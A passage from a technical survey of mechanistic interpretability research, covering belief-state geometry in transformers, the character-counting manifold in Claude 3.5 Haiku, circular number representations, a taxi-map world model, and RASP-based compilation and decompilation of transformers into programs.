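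The MLP then has to correct the difference. Take $q = 0.15$ and suppose each state emits its own token 60% of the time. For inputs made up only of As, the probability of the first state is:

| Input | Constrained belief | True belief |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| AA | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| AAA | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| a very long run of As | 0.93 | 0.82 |

Adding corrections overcounts repeated evidence, so the MLP needs to squeeze the points near the corners. The final activations match the true fractal, but Piotrowski and colleagues have no formula for what the MLP does. The match after attention also gets worse when the tokens are very informative about the state.

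Their best evidence comes from the unusual case where $q$ is above 1/3. Here $1-3q$ is negative, so the effect of a token should switch sign with every step. Attention weights cannot be negative, so a single head should fail. Transformers with one head did perform worse and formed an incomplete geometry. With two heads, one added and the other subtracted, and the predicted pattern appeared.

### Independent parts in separate subspaces

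A simplex over the hidden states of English would have far more dimensions than any residual stream. A network might save space by dividing the world into parts. Suppose that two hidden variables have three states each, and that the beliefs about them are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). A joint belief lists the probabilities of all nine combinations, starting with 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. These nine numbers add up to 1, so they vary in eight dimensions. The two separate beliefs vary in only 2 + 2 = 4, and anyone can recover the joint belief by multiplying. The saving grows quickly:

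| Three-state variables | Dimensions for a joint belief | Dimensions for separate beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 242 | 10 |
| 10 | 59,048 | 20 |

Tracking a separate belief about each variable loses no information as long as the variables stay independent once the tokens are known. If a token revealed only that two variables were in the same state, the beliefs about them would become correlated, and the separate beliefs would not capture that correlation.

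In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five such processes in parallel: three versions of Mess3 and two others whose beliefs also vary in two dimensions. They combined the five outputs into one token from a vocabulary of 432, so nothing in the data showed that a token had parts. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations. The theory predicts 10 for separate beliefs and 135 for a joint belief. Each process had its own subspace of about two dimensions, and these subspaces were nearly perpendicular. A model with 480 dimensions, more than enough for the joint belief, gave similar results.

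The team then replaced some tokens with random ones, which made it less accurate to keep separate beliefs about the five processes. An observer cannot tell which tokens are genuine, so the beliefs about the processes become correlated. Within a few hundred training steps, the networks still compressed their activations to about 10 dimensions. With 20% random tokens, the activations stayed near 10 dimensions, and with more noise they slowly expanded into more. This suggests that training favours separate beliefs even when they lose some accuracy.

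In these processes, however, each belief corresponds to exactly one prediction for that process's next output. The experiment shows that transformers separate their predictions into parts, but it can't show that they keep information about the future beyond these predictions, as the Random-Random-XOR network did.

### Searching in natural language

Nobody knows the hidden states of English, so any belief states found in a real language model can't be checked against the correct ones. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched for simplices in Google's Gemma-2-9B. From 16,384 sparse autoencoder features, it grouped those that point in similar directions. It then fitted a simplex to the activations of each group, and thirteen groups looked promising.

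A group of features can look like a simplex without representing a belief, because three features that are each active in a different context would also give three corners. Levinson tested whether a point's position in the simplex predicts the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single feature in the group. Three groups passed this test for points near the corners, and four passed it for points in the interior, where a mixture should matter most. Two groups passed both tests, so five of the thirteen passed at least one.

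None of the three comparison groups, made by grouping features at random, passed either test. But even if random groups passed as often as the real ones, all three would fail about a quarter of the time. Two of the random groups were also much larger than any real group, which gave the single-feature baseline more features to choose from.

Levinson also steered the model towards particular corners and had another language model judge whether the text changed as expected. The best score, 0.42, came from a group whose corners roughly correspond to first, second and third person. But a random group scored 0.36, and the grammatical-person group had failed the test on interior points. The two groups that passed both predictive tests have no clear meaning to steer towards.

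*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) adds a hidden variable to ordinary text to supply the missing ground truth. Jerpelea had a smaller Gemma model write 400,000 short documents and pushed its activations along one of eight unrelated feature directions at every token. A hidden ring of eight states determined which direction was active. The state stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea knew the ring and could calculate the steered model's word probabilities in each state, which made it possible to compute the correct belief at every token.

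A 110-million-parameter transformer trained on this text partly learned to track the variable. A linear readout of its activations explained 49% of the variation in the correct beliefs and identified the current state 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer. But on the same documents, the readout explained 41% of the variation for a control model trained on text in which the variable jumped to any state instead of a neighbour. Most of the readout's success therefore comes from recognising which direction is active, and only the remaining 8 percentage points suggest that the model learned the ring structure.

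The arrangement of the eight states is better evidence. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each state, using only text before the variable's first move so that traces of neighbouring states couldn't create a ring by accident. Of the 2,520 ways to order eight states around a ring, the true order fitted these averages best, but it did not stand out in the control models. This shows that the model learned something about how the variable moves, but Jerpelea did not test whether it uses what it learned.

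### Does the network use what we can read?

A linear readout shows only that information is present, and the network may not have learned to compute it. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on a four-state HMM and could read the beliefs from them well, but an untrained transformer worked about equally well. A readout of the last four tokens did as well or better. Riechers, Elliott and Shai, by contrast, found that random networks did not reproduce the geometry of Mess3. The influence of past tokens probably fades faster in the four-state process than in Mess3, so a few recent tokens nearly determine the current belief.

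The most direct challenge comes from a test on Shai's own Mess3 network. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) changed the network's final activations just enough to make the linear readout give a different belief, then checked whether the next-token probabilities changed to match. The probabilities hardly changed, so the readout that produced the near-perfect fractal relied on directions that the network does not use.

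The reason lies in ordinary regression. If we describe the activations by their principal components, which are uncorrelated directions, the readout's weight on each one is

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where cov is the direction's covariance with the belief, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, $n$ is the number of examples, and $\lambda$ is a penalty on large weights. Ordinary regression has $\lambda = 0$. A direction with a covariance of 0.5 and a variance of 1 then gets a weight of 0.5, while one with a covariance of 0.001 and a variance of 0.0001 gets a weight of 10. With $\lambda/n = 0.1$, the weights become 0.45 and 0.01. In the Mess3 network, over 90% of the ordinary readout's squared weight was on a single direction with almost no variance at all.

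Emneby and colleagues then tried readouts with a penalty, a method called ridge regression, and picked the penalty that gave the best steering:

| Readout | Error in reading the belief | Error after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.21 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |

The ridge readout produces a visibly distorted fractal, but steering with it mostly works. Its plane is fairly close, within 29 degrees, to one the team found by training directly on the results of interventions. The network has a belief plane that affects its output, but the sharpest picture of the fractal doesn't come from that plane.

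This result supports less of the theory than it seems to. The activations that Emneby and colleagues changed feed straight into the unembedding, and in Mess3 the next-token prediction determines the belief. Their test therefore shows that the plane controls the next prediction, but not that the network uses it to update beliefs. A stronger test would be to change the remembered bit in a Random-Random-XOR network and check whether its later prediction of the XOR changes.

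Interventions on other networks give mixed results. In the four-state experiment, replacing an activation with the average activation for another state moved the output towards that state's predictions when the tokens clearly revealed the state. The effect almost vanished when the tokens revealed little about the state, which is when tracking a belief would matter most.

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, prompted language models with HMM sequences. They could read the belief simplex from Qwen3-1.7B, and patching it changed the model's predictions as expected. But in the first few layers, the belief was sometimes readable even though patching it had no effect, and in OLMo-2-1B patching failed altogether. Patching also worked well when it used the predictions of a simpler algorithm that looks only at a fixed number of recent tokens. They conclude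 that the models use this kind of approximation instead of full belief updating.

The two accounts are more similar than they seem, because the constrained belief that Piotrowski and colleagues found after attention is also a weighted sum over past tokens, with weights that soon become negligible. Even in Mess3, the network may settle on an approximation. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained such a transformer for 100 times as long as Shai's. The error of the belief readout fell steadily for about 30 million steps, then rose and began to level off. If the network had been converging on exact beliefs, the error would have kept falling toward zero.

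Beliefs about a continuous quantity need a shape other than a simplex. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, prompted Llama 3.2 with random numbers from a normal distribution and found that its activations follow a curve as the distribution's mean changes. They then tried to shift its predictions from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500. Moving the activations in a straight line towards those for a mean of 700 made the predictions far too spread out, while moving them along the curve kept the spread much closer to the correct value.

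## Counting characters along a curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Llama 3.2 represents the mean of a normal distribution as a position on a curve, but this doesn't explain how a model could calculate with such a curve. The most detailed answer for a commercial model comes from Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line of text. A manifold is a smooth curve or surface, here the curve that activations trace as a quantity increases.

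### When to break a line

Emails, source code and court rulings often limit each line to a fixed number of characters. To predict the next token in such a document, a language model has to predict where the line breaks fall. A person can see the margin, but the model receives only a list of tokens, without their lengths or the line limit.

In the study's main example, the earlier lines imply a limit of 50 characters. The current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", is 42 characters long. The next word, "aluminum", needs nine characters including the space, so the model should predict a newline token. If the atomic number is 50, the next word is "tin", which needs four characters and fits.

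Gurnee and colleagues tested the model on prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, it predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

### Turning averages into a count

The embedding of each token already contains information about its length. Adding up the lengths is harder, because attention heads compute averages instead of sums.

A head can avoid this problem by also attending to the newline at the start of the line. Suppose the head gives each token in the line a weight of 0.05 and the newline the rest, and the newline's value is zero. After three tokens of 4, 5 and 3 characters, the head outputs 0.05 × (4 + 5 + 3) = 0.6. This output is proportional to the character count, but the scheme works for at most 20 tokens, because the newline's weight is then zero.

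The real heads are less exact. One head in the first layer attends only to the newline for about the first four tokens, and during those tokens its output represents a count of roughly 5 to 20 characters. Once the newline gets no attention, the output represents about 40 characters, or eight tokens of five characters each, with a correction if the tokens are unusually short or long. Other heads do the same over different ranges. The five most important heads in the first layer together explain 93% of the variation in the count, and eleven heads in the first two layers explain 97%. Gurnee and colleagues left the MLPs out of this analysis because attention affected the count about four times as much as they did.

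### Why the count lies on a rippled curve

The team averaged the residual-stream vectors for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation.

Storing the count along a single direction would work badly, even though a linear readout can predict it with an $R^2$ of 0.985. Each count has to be far enough from the next to survive noise, so the vector for 150 would have to be about 150 times as long as the vector for 1, and layer normalisation would remove most of the difference in length. Giving each count its own dimension would use 150 dimensions and make 41 as different from 42 as from 140, which would be a poor choice for a model whose counts are typically off by about five characters.

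A curve in a few dimensions is a compromise. As a made-up example, we can place each count $i$ on three circles, which turn by 2, 6 and 10 degrees per character. This gives a vector with six coordinates, which we scale to length 1. The dot product of two counts that differ by $d$ is then

$$f(d) = \tfrac13\big(\cos 2d^\circ + \cos 6d^\circ + \cos 10d^\circ\big)$$

| Difference between counts | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 |
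|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest circle alone | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| All three circles | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.00 | −0.22 | −0.19 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

With three circles, neighbouring counts are 3.4 times as far apart as on the slowest circle alone, even though the vectors aren't any longer. The tradeoff is that the similarity between distant counts ripples around zero, becoming negative at a difference of about 20 and positive again at about 35. The vectors in Claude 3.5 Haiku show the same pattern.

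Gurnee and colleagues call the ripples optimal because they appear in the best low-dimensional approximation of an ideal pattern, in which each count is similar only to its neighbours. A simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracts its neighbours and repels the rest, also produces ripples. These results explain why fitting many values into few dimensions causes ripples. But the ripples are optimal only relative to the ideal pattern, which the team chose and did not derive from the model's training objective.

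The model uses the curve to predict newlines. Removing the curve's subspace raised the loss substantially only where the next token was a newline. In the "aluminum" example, the team subtracted the average vector for a count of 42 and added the average for another count, which changed whether the model predicted a newline. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to produce this effect.

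### Rotating one curve against another

The model also needs the line width, which it stores on a second curve at the newline tokens, as the number of characters since the previous newline. "Boundary heads" compare the two curves. Their query and key matrices rotate one curve against the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. Before the rotation, the cosine similarity between any count and any width is at most about 0.25. Afterwards, it is almost 1 for matching pairs.

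In the made-up example, we can put the widths on the same three circles and let the query matrix turn each circle by five characters' worth, or 10, 30 and 50 degrees. On the slowest circle, a count of 40 is at 80 degrees, and the rotation gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.98 & -0.17 \\ 0.17 & 0.98 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.17 \\ 0.98 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This is the point at 90 degrees, which stands for a width of 45. The same happens on the other two circles, so the score between count $i$ and width $k$ becomes $f(k-i-5)$. For a line of 50 characters, the scores are:

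| Characters so far | Characters left | No rotation | Rotated by 5 | Rotated by 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | −0.22 | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| 35 | 15 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 45 | 5 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| 50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 |

The head rotated by 5 attends to the newline most strongly when five characters are left. The same matrix works for every width, so in a line of 80 characters the score peaks at a count of 75. If each number lay along a single direction, the score would be proportional to the count times the width, so it would only grow as the line got longer and could not peak at 75.

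One head is not enough, because the head rotated by 5 gives the same score with 10 characters left as with none. The head rotated by 15 gives different scores in these two cases. Claude 3.5 Haiku has the same problem, since one of its boundary heads gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left. It uses sets of about three heads with different offsets. Each head's output varies almost along a line, but the sum of their outputs traces a curve that spaces the possible values evenly. Two dimensions capture 92% of the variation in this curve, and changing the position on it changes the newline prediction.

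The rotation requires a matrix that slides the curve along itself. Such a matrix exists for a curve built from circles, but not for most rippled curves, including those from the simulation. Circles describe the model's curve fairly well. They explain at most 10% less of its variation than the best possible choice of the same number of dimensions.

### Will the next word fit?

Near its final layers, the model represents the number of characters left and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular subspaces. In the example, with each simplified to one axis, "aluminum" is at (8, 9), with eight characters left and nine needed, while "tin" is at (8, 4). A straight line through the points where the two numbers are equal separates the words that fit from those that don't. The decision is therefore linearly separable, and a later layer can make it with one weighted sum.

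The team calculated such a boundary from average activations and tested it on real text. Given one place with a line break and one without, it ranked them correctly 91% of the time. Some of its errors come from the model wrongly predicting the next word.

The account also predicted a way to make the model fail. In files that record code changes, "@@" marks the start of a new passage, and some of the counting heads attend to it instead of the previous newline. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt, without changing the line's length, drew these heads' attention away from the previous newline and disrupted the newline prediction. The team then tried 180 two-character strings. Most only moderately affected the newline's probability, which was originally 0.79. The few that disrupted it badly mostly came from code, and many of them also drew the heads' attention away from the previous newline.

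### What the curve adds to a list of features

Gurnee and colleagues began by breaking the activations into sparse features. They found ten that respond to the character count, each over its own range, such as 35 to 55 characters. Usually two are active at a time, and together the ten reconstruct the curve well. The features and the curve therefore describe the same representation.

The curve explains the comparison more simply than the features do. With ten features for the count and, say, ten for the width, describing a boundary head would take a table of 100 interactions. The rotation replaces the table with one rule and explains why the entries follow a pattern. It also led the team to correctly predict that the model would need more than one boundary head. They call the unnecessary detail in the feature description a "complexity tax".

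But the team needed the features. An earlier attempt using only probes and patching made little progress because they did not know that the count and the width were separate quantities, or that the width appears only at newlines. They found the curves by hand, which was possible because a script can calculate the correct count for any text. The choice of the next word has no such number, so they relied on features alone to study it.

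Much of the behaviour remains unexplained. The team did not work out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines into one limit, or how it handles uncertainty about the count or several plausible next words of different lengths. They also think that words made of several tokens require something beyond the simple boundary. Luger and colleagues found that one of the line-width heads also has unrelated roles.

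A replication on open models, *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, found that a model's size alone does not determine how well it predicts newlines. It also found features tuned to particular positions in the line, but their automatically generated labels often left out their role in counting.

### Circles, helices and single directions

Other quantities also lie on curves. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year on circles.

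Engels and colleagues define when a feature is truly multi-dimensional, because two ordinary features can also take up two dimensions, as a circle does. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude, for example, might be independent. A circle is irreducible because its coordinates depend on each other. On a unit circle, if the horizontal coordinate is 1, the vertical coordinate must be 0.

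The linear representation hypothesis includes two claims, that every feature lies along a single direction and that an activation is a sum of a few active features. The circles and the counting curve contradict only the first. Each still lies in a low-dimensional subspace, and the model can still add features together. Superposition then means packing many of these subspaces, instead of many single directions, into the same space.

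A model can represent numbers as points on a helix, which combines circles with a straight axis along which the numbers increase. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that three mid-sized language models add by using such helices and the clock mechanism known from modular addition. It compares the helix to decimal notation. A circle that repeats every 10 puts 14 and 24 at the same point, just as decimal notation gives both the last digit 4.

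Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, rather than by moving halfway around its circle of months. Later layers then convert 14 into February. The addition happens mostly in 28 neurons of one layer, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. Groups of these neurons handle circles that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, as in ordinary addition, rather than every 12.

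The best evidence comes from patching. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model typically answered "February". Patching in the other direction made the model answer an addition prompt with the sum from the months question in over 60% of cases, including answers that were exactly 100 too high. Even when the model named the wrong month, it had often calculated the right sum. Steering the circles directly also worked, but only at ten times their normal size, so other parts of the activations probably matter too.

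Engels and colleagues had found that intervening on the circles changes the answers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Both findings can be true if the circle supplies the starting month and the addition happens elsewhere. A model therefore does not necessarily calculate with a shape just because the shape is clearly visible. The counting study has better evidence that the model calculates with the shape it describes, because its team found the rotation in the weights of the heads that make the comparison.

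### A transformer small enough to draw

Any picture of the curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku leaves out most of the dimensions. In *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, Mahajne and Moldwin (2026) avoid this problem by training a transformer whose residual stream has only two dimensions. The model has one layer, one attention head and 32 neurons, and reads at most eight tokens at a time. The tokens are the numbers 0 to 10 and a plus sign. After each plus sign, the model must output the most recent even number.

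There are 12 tokens and 8 positions, so all 96 possible inputs to the attention head fit on one page. The even numbers are spread out, the odd numbers sit close together, and the plus sign is far from both. In the sequence 4 1 + 4 6 9 5 +, the query of the last plus sign points towards the keys of even numbers and away from those of odd numbers. Later positions score higher, so 6 scores higher than both 4s. The head adds the value of 6 to the vector of the plus sign, which moves that vector into the region of the plane where the model predicts 6.

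We can follow every vector here without projection. The neurons' role is less clear, since Mahajne and Moldwin map the output regions but do not explain how individual neurons create them. They studied only one trained model, and two dimensions would not be enough for a much harder task.

### A street map with interference

Geometry can also explain a model's mistakes. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, where each token is a turn such as "north" or "south-east". The best model chose legal turns 99% of the time, but a map reconstructed from its routes contained many streets that don't exist. They concluded that the model was far from having learned the real map.

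Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a fairly accurate map inside the same model. They calculated a direction for each of 4,516 intersections by averaging activations. For 99.6% of the intersections they tested, these directions identified the taxi's position at least 90% of the time. To test whether the model uses them, they replaced one intersection's direction with another's. In 93% of 200 test scenes, the model then made the correct move for the new position, compared with 8% for random directions. The evidence for streets is weaker, because when they inserted an intersection and then a move, the direction of the correct next intersection grew the most for only 76.6% of streets.

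A separate circular feature encodes the direction of the destination. Without it, the model still makes legal moves but rarely reaches distant destinations.

The illegal moves come from superposition. The residual stream has 1,600 dimensions, and 244 of them contain 90% of the variation among the intersection directions, so the directions overlap. Suppose the model writes the correct intersection with strength $s$, and another intersection's direction has a cosine similarity of $c$ with it. The wrong intersection then reads as $sc$, and it exceeds the correct one only if noise favours it by more than $s(1-c)$. With $c = 0.38$, this margin is 223 at a strength of 360, which is typical of harmless errors, but only 151 at a strength of 244, which is typical of harmful ones. The signal is weakest when a taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination, which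 almost never happened in training.

Many such errors are harmless because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions. Beckmann and colleagues call this affordance packing. If the model confuses two intersections that both allow a left turn, turning left is still legal, and the model can recover its true position from its record of earlier positions.

They sorted the illegal moves by cause:

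| What happens | Share of illegal moves |
|---|---|
| The signal is so weak that an unrelated intersection wins | 29% |
| An overlapping intersection with different legal moves wins | 25% |
| The correct intersection wins, but others still influence the move | 24% |
| The model begins to give up on a distant destination, and noise causes an error | 16% |

When the team added the correct intersection's direction after every move, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. In a harder test with forced detours, the success rate rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%. A stronger position signal prevents most illegal moves in ordinary rides, but most failures on detours remain.

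## Attention heads rewritten as programs

A program can describe, step by step, what a transformer does with its information. In *Thinking Like Transformers*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) designed a programming language for this purpose, called RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language). Each RASP operation corresponds to something that a part of a transformer can do.

### Counting letters in RASP

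A RASP variable holds one value for each position in the input. The language starts with `tokens`, which contains the input, and `indices`, which numbers the positions from 0. Arithmetic and comparisons act on each position separately, as an MLP does. Information moves between positions in two steps. First, `select` compares every pair of positions and marks the pairs that meet a condition, which gives a binary attention pattern. Then `aggregate` averages a variable over the marked positions, as a head averages its values.

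This program counts how often each letter occurs in a word that follows a start token:

```
same  = select(tokens, tokens, ==)
start = select(indices, 0, ==)
share = aggregate(same or start, indicator(indices == 0))
count = 1 / share - 1
```

The program gets a count out of an average much as the character-counting heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku do with the previous newline. Every position attends to the start token as well as to matching letters, and the start token has a value of 1 and everything else a value of 0. If a letter has $w$ matches, including itself, the average is $1/(1+w)$. For "hello", the results are:

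| Letter | Attends to | Output of the head | Count after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | start, h | 1/2 | 1 |
| e | start, e | 1/2 | 1 |
| l | start, l, l | 1/3 | 2 |
| l | start, l, l | 1/3 | 2 |
| o | start, o | 1/2 | 1 |

In a transformer, the embedding supplies the letters and positions, the query and key matrices select which positions to attend to, the value and output matrices determine what the head averages, and the MLP computes the last line of the program. RASP normally lets a position attend to later ones, but in a model where each position attends only to itself and earlier ones, the first "l" would get a count of 1.

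### Compiling programs into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár et al., 2023) presents a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. The compiler computes every value each variable could take, which is possible because the vocabulary and input length are limited. It turns each operation on single positions into an MLP and each pair of `select` and `aggregate` into an attention head. It then arranges these parts in layers and gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream. Multiplying the attention scores by 100 makes the softmax closely approximate the yes-or-no selections made by `select`.

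A compiled network's mechanism is known in advance, so researchers can check whether an interpretability method finds it. But compiled networks are unusually easy to interpret. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of the weights and activations are zero and that there is no superposition. A method could pass the test by relying on these properties and then fail on a trained model. Lindner and colleagues themselves call such tests a minimum bar.

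To make the networks more realistic, they trained a matrix that squeezes the residual stream into fewer dimensions. A compressed sorting network kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. The original used a separate dimension for each possible target position of a number, while the compressed network seemed to store the target position as a single quantity. The source program was therefore no longer a fully reliable description of the compressed network.

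Gupta and colleagues instead trained new transformers to imitate the compiled ones. During training, they swapped the same internal variable in both networks and rewarded matching outputs. They also penalised the new network if swapping any part outside the intended circuit changed its output. This produced weights much closer to those of ordinary trained models.

On 16 of these models, the circuit-finding method ACDC clearly outperformed another method that learns which components to keep. Earlier tests had not settled which of the two was better. However, each model performs only one task and has too few features to show superposition, so the benchmark leaves out one of the main difficulties of interpreting large models.

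Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, used models of this kind to train a neural network to predict which connections belong to a circuit. Its median score on held-out cases was 0.946, where 1 means that every true connection ranks above every false one and 0.5 is chance. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to these artificial models because they know of no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for an ordinary model.

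### A program that training does not find

Writing a RASP program for a task shows that a transformer can do the task, and the program's structure gives an upper limit on how many layers and heads the transformer needs. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of the predicted sizes on eight tasks, and the best model for each reached at least 96% accuracy. But the attention patterns fully matched the program's for only one task, counting with a start token. Their sorting program needs two layers, yet one-layer transformers averaged 99.0% accuracy. These seem to have counted how often each of the 100 possible tokens occurred and worked out the order from that. Unlike the program, this shortcut depends on a small alphabet. When the team also trained the network to match the program's attention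 patterns, it learned to sort in roughly the intended way, so the architecture could run the program even though ordinary training had found another solution.

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) restricted the architecture so that any trained network converts exactly into Python. Every variable has its own place in the residual stream, each head reads one variable for its queries and one for its keys, and each MLP is a lookup table. Training starts with mixtures of the possible choices and gradually narrows each mixture to a single choice.

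The programs exceeded 99% accuracy on five of seven tasks, but they are not what a person would write. A sorting program of about 300 lines uses many small rules of thumb. One head, for example, attends to a 1 for early output positions and a 4 for later ones. For many of the tasks, Friedman and colleagues could write a perfect program that their architecture can express but training fails to find.

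The original accuracy scores also hide how often complete answers are wrong, because they are calculated per token. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained such networks to list the values in a sequence from most to least frequent. The best baseline got 82.9% of tokens right but only 16.5% of complete answers.

Reading the code helped explain particular mistakes. One counting program answered every test sequence correctly but failed on a sequence of seven 4s. It counted to seven and then answered six, because seven had never appeared as an answer in training and was missing from its list of possible outputs. After retraining with added examples of larger counts, all five models answered all 335,922 possible inputs correctly.

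The frequency-ranking programs are harder to understand. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the answer should be 4, 3, 1, but one program gave 4, 4, 1. For the second place, the other parts of the program scored 3 slightly higher than 4, at 15.89 to 15.80. A correct count of the 4s then lowered the score of 3 by 8.58 and that of 4 by only 1.45, so the program output 4. This explains one error, but Lee and colleagues did not recover the overall algorithm of the program, which has more than 2,000 lines, so executable code that can be read line by line may still fail to explain the network.

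In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) aimed for shorter programs by making every variable a single number and typically giving each small MLP two inputs. An automated search then fitted a formula to each MLP. The researchers also tested whether each head copies from a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest number in a recent window. Heads that do neither were negligible or redundant on the paper's tasks.

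### Decompiling ordinary transformers

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) extracts programs from small GPT-2-style transformers without restricting the architecture. It uses D-RASP, a dialect of RASP that keeps the softmax and allows arbitrary matrices and functions. Any such transformer has an exact translation into D-RASP if a linear step can replace its layer normalisation. The method resembles path expansion, with a variable for each path and the MLPs kept as functions in the program.

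The translation is exact, but the resulting program can be enormous. For the task of finding the most frequent letter in a string, a network with one layer of four heads became a program of 56 lines, while a network with four layers of four heads became one of 16,201,616 lines. Huang and colleagues then removed every part that hardly affected the output and replaced learned matrices with simple ones where possible. Both programs shrank to three lines, which average the letters to get each one's share of the string and choose the largest.

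Another program checks brackets nested at most four deep. One head attends equally to everything, so its output contains the share of each symbol. The MLP allows another opening bracket if

$$\text{share of "("} - \text{share of ")"} < 4 \times \text{share of the start token}$$

After "(((", the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start token are 3/4, 0 and 1/4. A fourth bracket can open because 3/4 is less than 1. After "((((", both sides of the inequality equal 4/5, so no fifth bracket can open. As in the letter-counting program, the start token provides a fixed unit for converting averages back into counts.

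This work also tests the conjecture that a transformer trained on short inputs will succeed on longer ones if the task has a short program in a language like RASP-L. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) introduced RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP for models that attend only to earlier tokens. Huang and colleagues trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested on lengths up to 150. A program counted as a success if it matched the network's predictions throughout the input on at least 90% of inputs.

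| Tasks | Worked on longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Failed on longer inputs | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The pattern supports the conjecture, but a failure to decompile can mean that the network has no short program or that the method missed it. The method failed to decompile five networks that worked on longer inputs, and it failed on one bracket-checking network because the network's layer normalisation could not be made linear.

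The formal theory partly explains which programs to expect. Huang and colleagues proved that if D-RASP ignores positions, rounds its numbers and uses only certain weights, it computes exactly the same functions as C-RASP, a dialect based on counting and comparing. Earlier work linked C-RASP to success on longer inputs. C-RASP covers only part of a larger logic that can describe any transformer whose numerical precision grows slowly with input length. These theorems compare whole classes of functions, so they cannot identify the program in a particular network. The team extracted two different programs from two networks trained to copy strings in which no pair of neighbouring letters repeats. One program records groups of three letters in an MLP-like step, and the other uses only attention.

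### Programs for the heads of language models

Huang and colleagues doubt that a short RASP program could describe a whole language model, though one might describe parts of it. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) instead try to describe individual attention heads. They wrote programs for all 1,664 heads in BERT, GPT-2, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3.2-3B.

For each head, a separate language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, received a summary of the strongest weights in attention patterns recorded on simple children's stories. It then wrote a Python function that predicts the head's attention pattern from the text alone, with tools for identifying grammar. After seeing the function's best and worst predictions, the model revised it once. The whole library of functions cost about $150 to produce.

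To score a program, Hayes and colleagues compared its attention matrix $\hat A$ with the real one, $A$, using intersection over union:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}$$

If a head gives three tokens weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the program puts all the weight on the first, the score is 0.7/1.3, or 54%. Because each row of weights sums to 1, a score of 70% means that about 82% of the program's attention matches the head's.

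They then searched the library for the best program for each head. For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads and 99.9% of TinyLlama's, that program had been written for a different head. According to the paper's appendix, the search raised the average score from 46% to 61% for GPT-2 and from 28% to 67% for TinyLlama. The main text reports higher final averages of 69% for GPT-2 and 74% for TinyLlama, along with 79% for Llama. The gain suggests that many programs capture common patterns, and that the language model was often poor at explaining the head it was shown.

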